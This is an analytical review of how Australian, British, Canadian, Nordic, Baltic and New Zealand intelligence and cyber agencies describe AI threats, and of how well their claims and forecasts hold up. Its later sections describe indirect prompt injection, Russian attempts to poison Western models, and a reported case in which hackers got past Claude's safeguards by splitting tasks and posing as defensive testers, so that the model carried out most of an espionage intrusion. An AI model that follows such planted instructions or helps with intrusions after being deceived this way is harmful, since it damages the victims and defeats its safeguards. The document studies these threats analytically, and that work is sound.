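By June 2026, AI had nearly disappeared from Burgess's remarks. In the text that Gunaratna (2026) reprinted in *The changing Australian threat landscape*, he mentioned it once, just before inviting people to apply for jobs, to say that ASIO was adopting it as a tool. He also said that Australia had already become the more "dynamic, diverse and degraded" place that ASIO had predicted for the end of the decade, sixteen months after he published the prediction. This claim is hard to check because he gave no measure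 for any of the three adjectives. He did not return to what the outlook had said about AI.

Burgess did not mention AI in the speech, although it might have been relevant to much of what he described. ASIO had found state-backed hackers inside the network of a company that runs critical infrastructure. The hackers had obtained the login details of active users, including the IT staff who guarded the network, and were mapping it so that they could cripple it at a time of their choosing. Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss warns of active cyber threat to Aussie critical infrastructure* (2026) also quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence, who did not mention AI either. He said that the most effective attacks of this kind take time to prepare, so states have to begin in peacetime.

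In the espionage case, a foreign spy pretended to work for a consulting company, paid an Australian official for two reports on relations with Pacific countries, and then offered money for inside information on AUKUS. The official became suspicious and reported her. The method is almost the same as in 2024, and Burgess gave no sign that AI had improved it. This is only weak evidence against his forecast about more personal approaches, because he may have left out how she wrote her messages, and a case that ASIO solved may not be typical of those it missed.

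On radicalisation, Burgess talked about algorithms in 2025 but later complained more generally that social media amplifies grievances. He said that strangers online were often radicalising people within weeks, and that many gathered in encrypted chat rooms.

AI probably lost its place in the speech because of the Bondi Beach attack in December 2025, when two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration. Burgess spent much of the speech on terrorism and on whether ASIO had given it enough staff. ASIO probably did not think the danger from AI had passed. Four months after the speech, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, called AI an "unprecedented" threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). How often ASIO's director mentions AI is therefore a poor measure of the threat.

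The website of Australia's Office of National Intelligence (ONI) carries Burgess's 2024 and 2025 assessments. These are ASIO's speeches, not ONI's own view of all the evidence, so their appearance on a second official site is not further evidence for what they say about AI. The National Intelligence Community's *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), a short notice on the joint website of Australia's agencies, also refers readers to ASIO and lists terrorism, sabotage, espionage and foreign interference as the subjects of the speech.

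### MI5 in 2025 and 2026

AI became more prominent in MI5's speech as it disappeared from ASIO's. MI5's introduction to McCallum's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) highlighted fast-rising threats from states and near-record numbers of terrorism investigations, but did not mention AI. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reported that McCallum said in the speech that AI brings immense benefits but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. LBC's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* led with his remarks on AI systems that escape human control.

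In October 2026 McCallum said much more about people who misuse AI. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) gives AI its own heading, alongside Russia and Iran. McCallum said that AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders" and producing propaganda tailored to individuals. He said that MI5 had caught potential attackers trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and that drones with AI posed a new challenge. His greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might use AI to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens.

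The claim about potential attackers is the most valuable of these because it rests on people whom MI5 has caught, but reports of it differ in an important way. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quoted McCallum as speaking of terrorists "seeking to exploit AI". *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reported that terrorists were already exploiting it. Both can be true. A man who asks a chatbot about the entrances to a stadium is already using AI, but he is only seeking to exploit it if he could have learned as much from a map.

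McCallum's evidence is much the same as what Burgess offered in 2024. Both directors said their services had seen people with violent aims turn to AI for help, but neither said that this help made an attack more dangerous. McCallum's evidence is somewhat stronger because it concerns MI5's own investigations, while Burgess spoke only of extremists abroad. However, McCallum did not say how many cases there were or identify a model or plot.

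The warning about biological weapons is different because it describes no actual case. McCallum called them the greatest concern about misuse, which ranks them by how bad they would be, not how likely they are. He could think such an attack very unlikely and still put it first, since a new pathogen might kill far more people than any bomb.

Reuters quoted McCallum as saying that AI was speeding up the contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, but he did not say which side was gaining more. CNN's headline, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), mentions threats but not defenders. Someone who read only the headline would think that MI5 had said who benefits more, a question the AIVD also left open.

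Much of what McCallum said about states had little to do with AI. Britain and its allies have expelled about 1,000 Russian officials from embassies since the invasion of Ukraine, and he said Russia therefore had to rely on local volunteers and hired criminals. A chatbot might help Russian officers write to these recruits, but it does not explain why Russia needs them. Operations linked to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain.

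MI5 also launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre. The centre is better evidence of how seriously the service takes AI than the word "supercharging" is, because it uses staff who could be watching suspects instead. It does not show how much harm AI has done.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith praised McCallum for giving AI a prominent place in his speech, because any militant group with internet access can now produce highly personalised content. As an example, she cited a 2024 video that appeared on a platform affiliated with Islamic State after the attack on a Russian concert hall. It showed a news presenter in a helmet and combat fatigues, whom supporters of the group had generated with AI.

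She also thought McCallum undersold the role of social media algorithms, which he mentioned only in passing. Burgess had given them more weight in 2025. If Pandith is right, the algorithms that choose British teenagers' next video may do more to radicalise them than any other kind of AI, and a centre that looked only at how terrorists use chatbots would miss this. Her example doesn't settle the question, because the video shows only that supporters of Islamic State can make convincing propaganda, not how it reached viewers or whether it persuaded any of them.

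### CSIS in November 2025

Rogers has said the least about AI. In CSIS's *The Canadian Security Intelligence Service Director’s Annual Speech*, his first as director, he covered extremism, foreign interference and espionage, and mentioned AI only in his conclusion, after remarking that he could say much more. His full statement on AI was that advances in technology, including AI, "have increased the sophistication of foreign states and other actors".

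Rogers's claim is worded more strongly than ASIO's in 2025, because he said that technology *has* already helped foreign spies, while Burgess said that AI *will* help them. But AI is only one of the technologies Rogers meant. He did not name any of the states or explain what they can now do that they couldn't do before, so outsiders cannot check the trend he reported.

He was more precise about cases. He said that nearly one in ten of CSIS's terrorism investigations included someone under 18. He also said that CSIS had told several Canadian companies that the European firms trying to buy their goods were fronts for Russian agents, and the companies refused to sell. He said CSIS had seen some foreign interference in the federal election of spring 2025, but nothing that affected Canada's ability to hold a free and fair vote. He did not connect AI with any of this. The sentence about Russian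 proxies in CSIS's annual report gives slightly more detail about what the service has seen adversaries do with AI.

### Self-interest and public warning

Critics of these speeches object that the audience has to take them on trust. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), in the left-wing British newspaper Morning Star, complained that the press treats a spy chief's political claims as neutral when it would call the same words from a politician partisan. It also complained that the evidence is always said to be too sensitive to share. McCallum accepted in his 2025 speech that the courts had "justly criticised" MI5 for giving false evidence to three of them, the BBC reported. The case did not involve AI, but it is a good reason not to treat an unsupported statement from MI5 as settled.

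*“Far-Left Activists”, Antisemitism and Expanding Powers All Featured in ASIO’s Threat Assessment*, published by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers, discussed the 2026 speech together with the expansion of ASIO's questioning powers. It also accused Burgess of scattering abstract stories "like breadcrumbs" that later take shape in the press. Ben Scott of the Australian National University was friendlier but had a related concern about the 2024 speech, in which Burgess said that an unnamed former politician had sold out the country. Scott (2024) wrote that the speculation about who the politician was may have obscured Burgess's intended message.

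The passages on AI give this criticism some support. At the Press Club, Burgess moved from AI to encryption and urged technology companies to help ASIO read messages for which it had a warrant. He stressed that he was not asking for new laws, powers or money. Soon after his sentence on AI, Rogers said that CSIS would have to adopt technology and use data in new and more significant ways. Both speakers told their audiences that adversaries have a powerful new technology, and shortly afterwards said what their services needed.

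Warnings also protect a service after an attack. Two months after the Bondi attack, in ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026), Burgess reminded senators that he had repeatedly expressed concern about rising antisemitism, and that ASIO had said the most likely attack would come from one person or a small group with easily obtained weapons. He was entitled to say so, but it means that a director gains if he warns of something and it happens, and loses almost nothing if it doesn't. With a danger as broad as AI, warning of everything is therefore the safest course for his reputation.

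The case for speaking publicly is strongest where the public can act on the information. Burgess said he revealed the spy team in 2024 so that Australians could recognise, avoid and report an approach, and so that the spies and their bosses would know ASIO had identified them. In 2025 he added that a security service cannot solve radicalisation alone, because parents, schools, doctors and technology companies often see a troubled teenager long before ASIO does.

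There is some evidence that this works. The official in the AUKUS case reported the false consultant, as Burgess had asked people to do, but might have done so anyway. Burgess also said that after ASIO publicly named Iran as the sponsor of arson attacks on Jewish targets, the Iranian backers of one organiser "lost their enthusiasm" and the organiser ended up in prison in Iraq. Gunaratna cites an Iraqi announcement of the arrest of a man he identifies as that organiser, so part of the story has a source outside ASIO. But the announcement was about drugs and does not confirm why the man lost his protection.

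Most of the warnings about AI neither show spies that they have been identified nor help the public respond. A spy who hears that AI will increase the volume of espionage doesn't learn that ASIO has identified him, and a parent can't do much with the news that technology has made foreign states more sophisticated. The remark about tailored approaches is more useful, because a civil servant who heard it would know not to trust a message just because it was well written and personal. McCallum's statement about potential attackers could also be useful if he said what they had asked for, since AI companies could then look for similar requests. He could do this without naming a suspect or a source, but it would also show other attackers which questions to avoid.

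## Yearly outlooks from the Nordic and Baltic states, New Zealand and other allies

Burgess and McCallum mostly did not say when the dangers they described would arrive. Yearly outlooks should be easier to check because they are meant to forecast the year ahead. The *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) from PST, Norway's security service, forecasts how foreign states will use AI against Norwegian organisations up to the end of December 2026.

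The other detailed passages come from foreign intelligence services. The Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2026* (2026) and the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) deal mainly with Russia, China and military power. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* is a chapter about the chatbot DeepSeek.

None of these three countries has a company that leads in *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models available, so their citizens mostly use American or Chinese models. This may be why two of the services worry about a less familiar danger, that a foreign state could influence the answers people get from chatbots.

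| Service | Claim | Wording | Evidence offered | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PST | AI will play a key role in state hacking of Norwegian organisations (tool) | "We expect" | No case | End of 2026 |
| Norwegian Intelligence Service | Russian actors make fakes with AI; someone has tried to feed Western models manipulated information (tool) | Stated as fact | Kinds of fake, but no named operation | Already happening |
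| Norwegian Intelligence Service | States could use AI to design biological weapons (tool) | "Could" | No case | None |
| Danish Defence Intelligence Service | China transfers AI know-how from the West (target) | Stated as fact | Names of Chinese institutions that work with the military | Already happening |
| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | DeepSeek spreads Chinese propaganda and learns from its users (tool) | Stated as fact | Sample questions and answers | Already happening |

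### A forecast with a deadline

PST expects Norwegian organisations to face "cyber operations from state actors in which AI plays a key role" in 2026. It reasons that attackers can use AI at every stage of a data breach, so they need fewer people. They can also use it to make fake pictures, video, text or sound to support a false identity.

This forecast is better than most in the annual reports and speeches because it names the attackers, the victims and the year. Its weak point is the phrase "key role", which is open to interpretation. PST describes how Iranian hackers pose as journalists, suggest an online meeting to an activist, and after a long conversation trick the activist into installing malicious software or giving away a password. If a hacker used a language model to write fluent Norwegian and a cloned voice for the meeting, analysts could disagree about whether AI had played a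 key role, since the Iranians were already fooling people without it.

The forecast is also too easy to fulfil. A single operation would be enough, and AI is so widely available that it would be surprising if no state hacker had relied on it against any Norwegian target all year. Hardly anything could prove it wrong either, since victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Norway's services publish their assessments in the first quarter of each year, so PST could soon provide the kind of count that the annual reports lack.

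PST has a scale of standard probability terms, which does not include "we expect", and uses it only for political violence. It gives an "even" chance that Islamist extremists will attempt an attack in Norway in 2026, and the same chance for right-wing extremists. Those forecasts are easier to score because police and courts can usually recognise an attempted attack.

None of the recent cases that PST describes involves AI. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon broke into vulnerable network devices in Norwegian organisations. A pro-Russian group hacked a Norwegian dam in 2025. The operation was unsophisticated and could have done little damage, but it attracted a lot of attention. North Koreans with forged identity documents have been getting remote jobs as software developers at Norwegian and other Western companies, and their salaries may help pay for nuclear weapons. AI would be especially useful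 in the North Korean scheme, which depends on false identities and competent code, but PST does not make that connection.

It doesn't connect AI with sanctions evasion either. Its list of warning signs for exporters includes a customer with no website or an unprofessional one. This sign is becoming less useful, because anyone can now use AI to make a respectable website for a shell company in an afternoon. Other signs should stay useful for longer. For example, a buyer might name a port or a warehouse as the final user of a navigation system, which is strange however well the order is written.

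### Propaganda in a small language

PST is more confident that extremists will use AI for propaganda than for violence. It says that Islamist groups and their supporters *will* use AI to translate material and make videos and images, but only that extremists *may* use AI tools such as chatbots in planning attacks. It adds that right-wing extremists would mainly use these tools to gather information. The difference in wording is sensible because propagandists elsewhere in Europe already use AI, while PST gives no example of an attacker whom AI helped.

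The claim about translation matters more in Norway than in Britain. PST says that only a small share of Islamist propaganda is available in Norwegian and expects some more to appear. Until recently, a group that wanted to publish in Norwegian had to find one of the few supporters who wrote it well. AI removes that obstacle for every small language. The effect may still be modest, because many young Norwegians read English and much of the material is short videos that need few words.

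PST expects Islamists to keep using knives, guns, home-made bombs and vehicles in attacks. It also says reliable, high-capacity guns remain technically hard to make with a 3D printer. A chatbot can give an attacker information about a target or a weapon, but the attacker still has to get the weapon and use it.

### Estonia's test of DeepSeek

The AIVD discussed DeepSeek as a sign of China's technical progress, while the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service is more concerned with the chatbot's answers. The Estonian service asked DeepSeek about Estonia, China and the war in Ukraine, in English and Chinese, and compared some of the answers with those of unnamed Western AI systems.

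The service found that DeepSeek's answers became more evasive and ideological as the questions approached the present. DeepSeek described Estonia's return to independence in 1991 and the 2007 riots known as the Bronze Night in fairly neutral terms. It was much less forthcoming about Lu Shaye, who as China's ambassador to France said on television in 2023 that former Soviet republics, which include Estonia, had no effective status under international law. DeepSeek often replied that it could not answer. In one Chinese-language answer it said that people had misunderstood the ambassador, without explaining what he had said. The Western systems summarised the interview and the Baltic states' reactions.

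When the service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80% of the answer consisted of official Chinese talking points, although the question had not mentioned China. The service also asked about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where investigators found the bodies of hundreds of civilians after Russian troops withdrew. The answer described the reports and investigations, then praised China's support for peace. When the service asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there, DeepSeek refused to answer.

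This is good evidence that the chatbot's answers were slanted, and readers can check it themselves, which is unusual for evidence published by an intelligence service. But the service doesn't report how many questions it asked, when it asked them or which version of DeepSeek it used. Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may have changed the model since. A stronger test would ask several named models each question on a fixed list a hundred times and report how often each model refused.

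The service's explanation of the slant is less convincing than its examples. An answer from DeepSeek about the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine where fighting began in 2014, introduced Beijing's position with the words "We believe". The service treats this as clear proof that DeepSeek was copying text from official statements. It may have been, but a model trained on thousands of Chinese government statements can also produce new sentences in the same style. The service also quotes DeepSeek's description of its own guidelines, which is weak evidence because chatbots' descriptions of their own design are as prone to error as their other answers.

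The service concludes from these answers that Beijing aims to spread a distorted view of the world in the West. A more ordinary explanation is that Chinese developers have to censor their products at home, and DeepSeek's makers may simply have offered the same product abroad. One of the service's own examples fits this explanation better. In 2022 Estonia left the "16+1", a forum for China and countries in central and eastern Europe. The English version of DeepSeek gave a reason for leaving, while the Chinese version gave none. If the main purpose were to mislead Westerners, the English version should have been more heavily censored than the Chinese one.

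The motive makes no difference to the person reading the answer. People outside Estonia are probably most at risk, because Estonians know what happened in their own country. Someone in Portugal who asks whether Estonia has ever criticised China would get a polite paragraph about good relations and have no reason to doubt it. The service gives no figures on how many people ask such questions or whether the answers change their minds.

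### What users give away

The Estonian service also warns that every question helps to train Chinese AI. It links this to China's plans to use AI in cities, ports, vehicles and power grids, which require data about how people behave. Millions of conversations could well help DeepSeek build a better chatbot, but a question about Bucha seems unlikely to help China use AI in its ports.

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, however, and an organisation that runs a copy on its own computers does not have to send its questions to China. An Estonian ministry that did this would avoid the data collection, but it would still get slanted answers if the developer had trained the slant into the model. Banning the app from officials' phones would not rule out slanted answers either, because another company might build its product on DeepSeek without telling its customers.

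The questions people type into a chatbot may be what an intelligence service values most. An official who asks a chatbot to improve a draft speech gives the draft to the company that runs it. PST points out that Chinese companies are legally required to cooperate with their country's intelligence services, and the Danish Defence Intelligence Service warns that China can gain access to digital products such as routers. Both were writing about equipment and infrastructure, and neither mentions chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to any online service that stores its users' questions in China.

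### Russian attempts to influence Western models

The Norwegian Intelligence Service reports attempts to feed manipulated information into Western language models so that the models respond in line with Russian interests. Russia has no chatbot that is popular in the West, so it would have to influence other countries' models.

Propagandists can do this in two main ways. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a propagandist can publish thousands of articles and hope that some end up in the training data. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and for these a false article near the top of the search results may be enough. The first method could affect a model for as long as people use it. The second works faster, but the effect disappears if the search engine drops the page.

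The service does not say which method it means, who made the attempts, which models they targeted or whether any attempt worked, so its statement is evidence of an intention, not of an effect. Small countries could be more exposed than large ones, because there is less text about them to outweigh the false articles. The service says that Russia wants to influence attitudes to Norwegian defence policy and gain more freedom of action in Svalbard, Norway's Arctic archipelago. A hundred planted articles about an obscure dispute in Svalbard might outnumber the genuine ones, which could not happen with an American presidential election.

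This also affects the Estonian test, which judged answers against those of Western systems. If Russian attempts to influence those systems succeeded, the standard would be least reliable on the subjects where the Estonians needed it, such as Bucha. Norway could still use the Estonian method on Western models, asking the same questions about Svalbard every month in Norwegian, English and Russian to see whether Russian claims begin to appear.

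The Norwegian service also says that Russian actors use AI to produce text, images, video and sound on a large scale. According to the service, they have made fake videos that imitate news organisations and heads of state during European elections, and have cloned the voices of experts and academics. It does not name any election or victim, or say how many people the fakes reached.

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service devotes a chapter to the covert means Russia uses against the West and does not mention AI in it. Its example of disinformation is an invented quotation, which could be produced without AI. Someone attributed it to a Danish member of parliament in early 2025, probably as part of a Russian operation to damage relations between Denmark and the United States over Greenland.

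### Chips, drones and research partners

The Danish service writes about AI mostly as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. It applies its probability scale to one claim involving AI, that a global economic crisis would be "highly likely" (above 90%) if the two countries fought over Taiwan. The reasons are China's importance to the world economy and Taiwan's production of the advanced chips used in AI data centres and Western weapons.

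The 90% applies only if there is a war, and the service gives no figure for the chance of one. If the chance of such a war over some period were 5%, the chance of a war followed by a crisis would be at least 4.5%. The service thinks China is highly unlikely to be capable of a successful invasion at present, but will probably meet its goal of being ready to attempt one by 2027. China could impose a blockade sooner, which might be enough to stop chip shipments.

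The danger is that a distant war would leave Danish companies short of the computing power they rely on. It fits none of the three categories, because nobody would be stealing or misusing AI and no AI system would have gone wrong.

The service also says that the United States is using its economic and technological strength as instruments of power, "also against allies and partners". Its example is the threat of high tariffs, and it does not mention AI services. But a Danish hospital that came to depend on an American model would be exposed to the same kind of pressure. Switching to a Chinese model would bring back the problems that worry the Estonians.

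On military AI, the Danish service says only that AI could be useful in drone warfare, mainly because software on board could find the target if an enemy jammed the radio link between a drone and its operator. The Norwegian Intelligence Service describes the drones in Ukraine without mentioning AI. Most of the long-range drones that crash into their targets follow a route programmed in advance, and operators with video goggles steer the smaller ones. Russia has launched more than 5,000 attack drones a month since the summer of 2025, so drones changed the war on a huge scale before they needed much AI.

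The Danish service's most practical warning concerns universities. Like the BfV, it describes China's state programmes for acquiring foreign technology, including AI, and it calls these efforts the greatest threat to Danish research, innovation and technology. It says the law requires a large share of Chinese universities to work with the armed forces, and names Beijing University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Such civilian institutions work with military researchers in several fields, including AI.

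A Danish professor can act on this by checking a proposed partner against the names. But these are some of China's best research institutions, so avoiding them would mean giving up much of the benefit of cooperation. The service says that joint research may help the Chinese military "in some cases", but doesn't explain how to identify those cases.

Chinese researchers must report any software flaw they find to the authorities within two days, and PST expects Chinese intelligence to learn of flaws found in joint projects with Norwegians. A joint project that used AI to search for flaws would be especially risky, since it could find many before the software's makers had fixed any.

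### Biological weapons

McCallum's greatest fear about misuse was that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, whereas the Norwegian Intelligence Service focuses on states. It says that Russia and China both have the expertise and facilities to produce such weapons, and that combining AI with biotechnology makes it possible to design new toxic substances and microorganisms with chosen properties.

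It gives two examples of what could follow. In the first, someone uses AI to design a toxic substance that "standard analyses" would miss, then orders it from a commercial supplier. The service does not say whether it means the checks that suppliers run on orders or the tests that a laboratory would run after an attack. Better screening by suppliers would help only if it means the suppliers' checks.

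In the second, a state uses AI to search large collections of genetic data for traits unique to its intended targets, either people or crops, and develops a weapon that harms only them. This is more plausible for crops, since farmers often plant whole regions with genetically similar varieties. Human populations overlap so much genetically that a weapon designed for one nation would probably miss many of its members and harm many outsiders.

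This passage describes only what states "could" do. The service reports no attempt to do any of it, so the warning is general, and the service gives no timeframe.

### Accidents

PST defines a threat as "an intention that could lead to an adverse event", held by someone with the capability to cause it. This definition excludes harm that AI causes without anyone intending it, such as the blackout imagined for Canada. PST tells organisations to consider other risks as well, but leaves that to them.

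The two military services do discuss accidents, sometimes in detail. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service says that most damage to cables in the Baltic Sea comes from anchors, fishing gear and bad weather, and that the number of incidents has stayed at about the level of the past decade. This is a useful correction when many people suspect Russia whenever a cable breaks. The closest either service comes to describing AI as a hazard is the Norwegian Intelligence Service's warning that Russian drones may stray into NATO airspace because of jamming, weather, technical errors or faulty programming.

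Their mandates evidently allow them to assess harm that nobody intended, at least when a hostile state might be blamed for it or has built the machine. Neither considers unintended harm from AI. A drone that chose its own targets could make the same kind of mistake as one with a faulty route, and its owner might find the mistake harder to explain.

### Why the outlooks differ

PST and the Norwegian Intelligence Service publish at the same time and share the same Russian border and small AI industry, so the differences in what they say about AI must come mostly from their jobs. PST discusses AI in connection with hacking and extremism but leaves it out of its section on influence operations, while the Norwegian Intelligence Service discusses it in connection with influence and biological weapons. PST writes partly for companies that have to protect themselves. The Intelligence Service, which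 reports to the chief of defence, studies what other states can do.

The Danish outlook also omits some topics because other agencies cover them. The Danish Resilience Agency assesses the cyber threat, and the Danish Security and Intelligence Service publishes the assessment of espionage. The outlook is therefore not evidence that Danish officials think AI is unimportant to hackers.

A country's distance from Russia explains less about its concerns over AI than one might expect. The foreword to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's report (2026) is about deterring Russia, and the first chapter covers Russian foreign policy, but the chapter on AI is about China. Estonia's concern there depends on who makes the chatbots, not on its border with Russia.

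New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, gives AI a prominent place in its threat reports. In the foreword to *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (NZSIS, 2026), Director-General Andrew Hampton lists rapid advances in AI among the forces affecting all countries, alongside geopolitical shifts, polarised societies and economic pressure. In its announcement of the report, NZSIS (2026) named generative AI as one of several emerging areas of focus. The previous edition said that recent advances in AI had had "a particularly outsized impact" on the threats facing the country.

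A service with no war nearby may have more room in its reports for technology, though a handful of reports is too few to establish that. NZSIS also said that technology gives hostile actors a reason to target New Zealand and shapes how they do it, which covers AI as both a target and a tool.

The size of a country's AI industry seems to matter most when its security services discuss AI as a target for spies. Neither the two Norwegian services nor the Danish one report the theft of an AI model. The Norwegian Intelligence Service lists maritime, communications and navigation equipment as the Norwegian technology that Russia, China and Iran want. Norwegian companies are good at making such equipment, while the most advanced AI models are more likely to be found in California.

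## Cyber agencies' forecasts and the operations recorded since

PST expected AI to play a "key role" in hacking during 2026 but did not explain what that meant. Cyber agencies tend to be more precise because they break an attack into stages and judge how much AI helps with each.

A typical intruder starts by finding out which people and computers an organisation has. They then get in by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw, run malicious code, move from one computer to the next, and copy or lock the data they want. A language model that writes excellent deceptive emails might be useless for the later steps. A company that hears only that hackers "use AI" therefore learns very little about what to fix.

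### Britain's forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It later published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (7 May 2025), and then *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which forecasts to 2028.

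The 2025 forecast is the best to check because it covers separate stages and more than half of its period has passed. The percentages below come from the British yardstick.

| Stage | The NCSC's judgement in May 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Attackers already use AI for this | Almost certain (95% or more) |
| Deceptive messages | Attackers already use AI for this | Almost certain |
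| Exploiting known flaws | AI will make attackers better at this by 2027 | Almost certain |
| Finding unknown flaws | AI will improve skilled attackers' methods | Highly likely (80–90%) |
| Writing malicious code | Attackers already use AI for basic code | Almost certain |
| Avoiding detection | Skilled attackers will use AI-enabled automation by 2027 | Highly likely |
| Sorting stolen data | Attackers already use AI for this | Almost certain |
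| A whole advanced attack without people | Someone will develop this by 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) |

Half of these judgements describe what attackers were already doing. The forecasts concern software flaws, avoiding detection and full automation. The NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find flaws and write the code to exploit them.

It also predicted that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial or freely available models. Skilled criminals were highly likely to get around the safeguards on those models and sell the resulting tools as a service. Novices would become more capable as a result, though "from a low base".

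The NCSC also predicted that attackers would almost certainly use companies' own AI systems as a way in. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system then reads and follows. If a firm has connected its AI assistant to its email and customer records, the attacker may be able to reach both without stealing a password. The NCSC said that this and similar techniques already worked, and warned that developers racing to release the best model might neglect security.

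### Canada and Australia

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) released its current forecast, the *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, on 30 October 2024. The Centre treats AI as amplifying existing threats, and its broad judgement is that state-sponsored and financially motivated threats are "increasingly likely" to affect Canadians. This phrase compares one year with another without giving a probability, so a rise from 10% to 15% would fit it as well as a rise from 50% to 90%.

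The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) writes mainly about the past year. In the foreword to its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, released in October 2026, defence minister Richard Marles called AI "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape". The report says more specifically that defenders used to have months to install a fix before attackers exploited a flaw, but "now they have days, sometimes only hours". *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) points out, however, that ASD gave no data linking the faster exploitation to AI and acknowledged that AI has "not introduced new cyber threats".

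In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. ASD's later description of the gap as "sometimes only hours" fits that forecast, but ASD did not publish the typical gap for each year, which would be much better evidence.

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a joint statement that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". This warning was much more urgent than the NCSC's a year earlier, which discussed changes "to 2027 and beyond".

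### Intrusions that AI developers reported

Unlike a security service, an AI developer can usually see what an attacker asked its model to do.

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, described the most detailed case from 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

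The hackers built a system that divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and they told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

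This covers almost every stage in the NCSC's forecast. It also includes moving through a network, which the NCSC had not listed four months earlier among attackers' current uses of AI.

Claude's mistakes slowed the hackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. An intruder who trusts a false report may waste a day or set off an alarm by trying a bad password.

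Google's threat intelligence group reported a simpler use of AI the same month. APT 28, the Russian military hacking group that the BfV describes without mentioning AI, had deployed malware in Ukraine that used a freely available language model to write commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents. This is a named example of what the Dutch services describe when they say that Russian hackers automate some attacks partly with AI. It is good evidence that Russian hackers use AI but not that they gain much from it, since a competent programmer could have written the commands in a few minutes.

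Criminals were not far behind states. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to work out how much money to demand from them. The NCSC had expected skilled criminals to build AI tools and sell them to others, but this criminal used an ordinary commercial product.

### How far to trust these reports

Each company can see only how its own models are used. If a hacker uses Claude to study a target and a Chinese model to write the malicious code, Anthropic sees at most half of the operation. No developer sees what happens when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, which careful hackers have good reason to do. Developers' reports may therefore overrepresent careless hackers, and a low number of reports would not mean that few hackers use AI.

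The companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Reporting that a model can do most of a spy team's work, and that the company caught the spies, makes the model look powerful and the company look responsible. Anthropic, which sells AI to defenders, used its account of the Chinese campaign to argue that defenders should use AI too. But the account was also embarrassing, because the hackers had got past its safeguards with a fairly simple lie, and a company that only wanted good publicity might have kept quiet about that.

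Outsiders cannot easily check the details because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies would need to search their own networks for the same group. The figure of 80–90% is Anthropic's own estimate, and it depends on what counts as work. If Claude sent ten thousand routine requests and a person made five decisions about which organisations to attack, counting actions would understate the importance of the person's role.

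A developer and a security service could give better evidence of an intrusion together, because the developer has the requests sent to its model and the service may have the victim's computers. If both sets of records showed the same intrusion at the same hour, readers would have to take far less on trust.

### Was the forecast on full automation too cautious?

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed by 2027. It added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

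Anthropic's case, four months later, is consistent with the NCSC's forecast. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, and the attack was arguably not "advanced" because they relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. But people made only a handful of decisions, so the attack was close to fully automated, and a reader of the forecast would probably not have expected that by September.

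In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests, with no hacker steering them. These incidents bear directly on the NCSC's forecast, which was about the development of automated attacks, not their use by criminals or spies. It is debatable whether the break-ins were advanced enough to count, because the NCSC did not define "advanced".

An event with a 25–35% chance should happen about three times in ten, so one such event can't show that the estimate was wrong. The sentence about people staying in the loop is easier to criticise because it has no probability attached and reads like a certainty. It understated what AI could do, even though people were still involved in the state-linked campaign that Anthropic described. The NCSC partly protected itself by warning that "technical surprise is likely", but readers can't do much with a warning that the rest of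 the document may be out of date.

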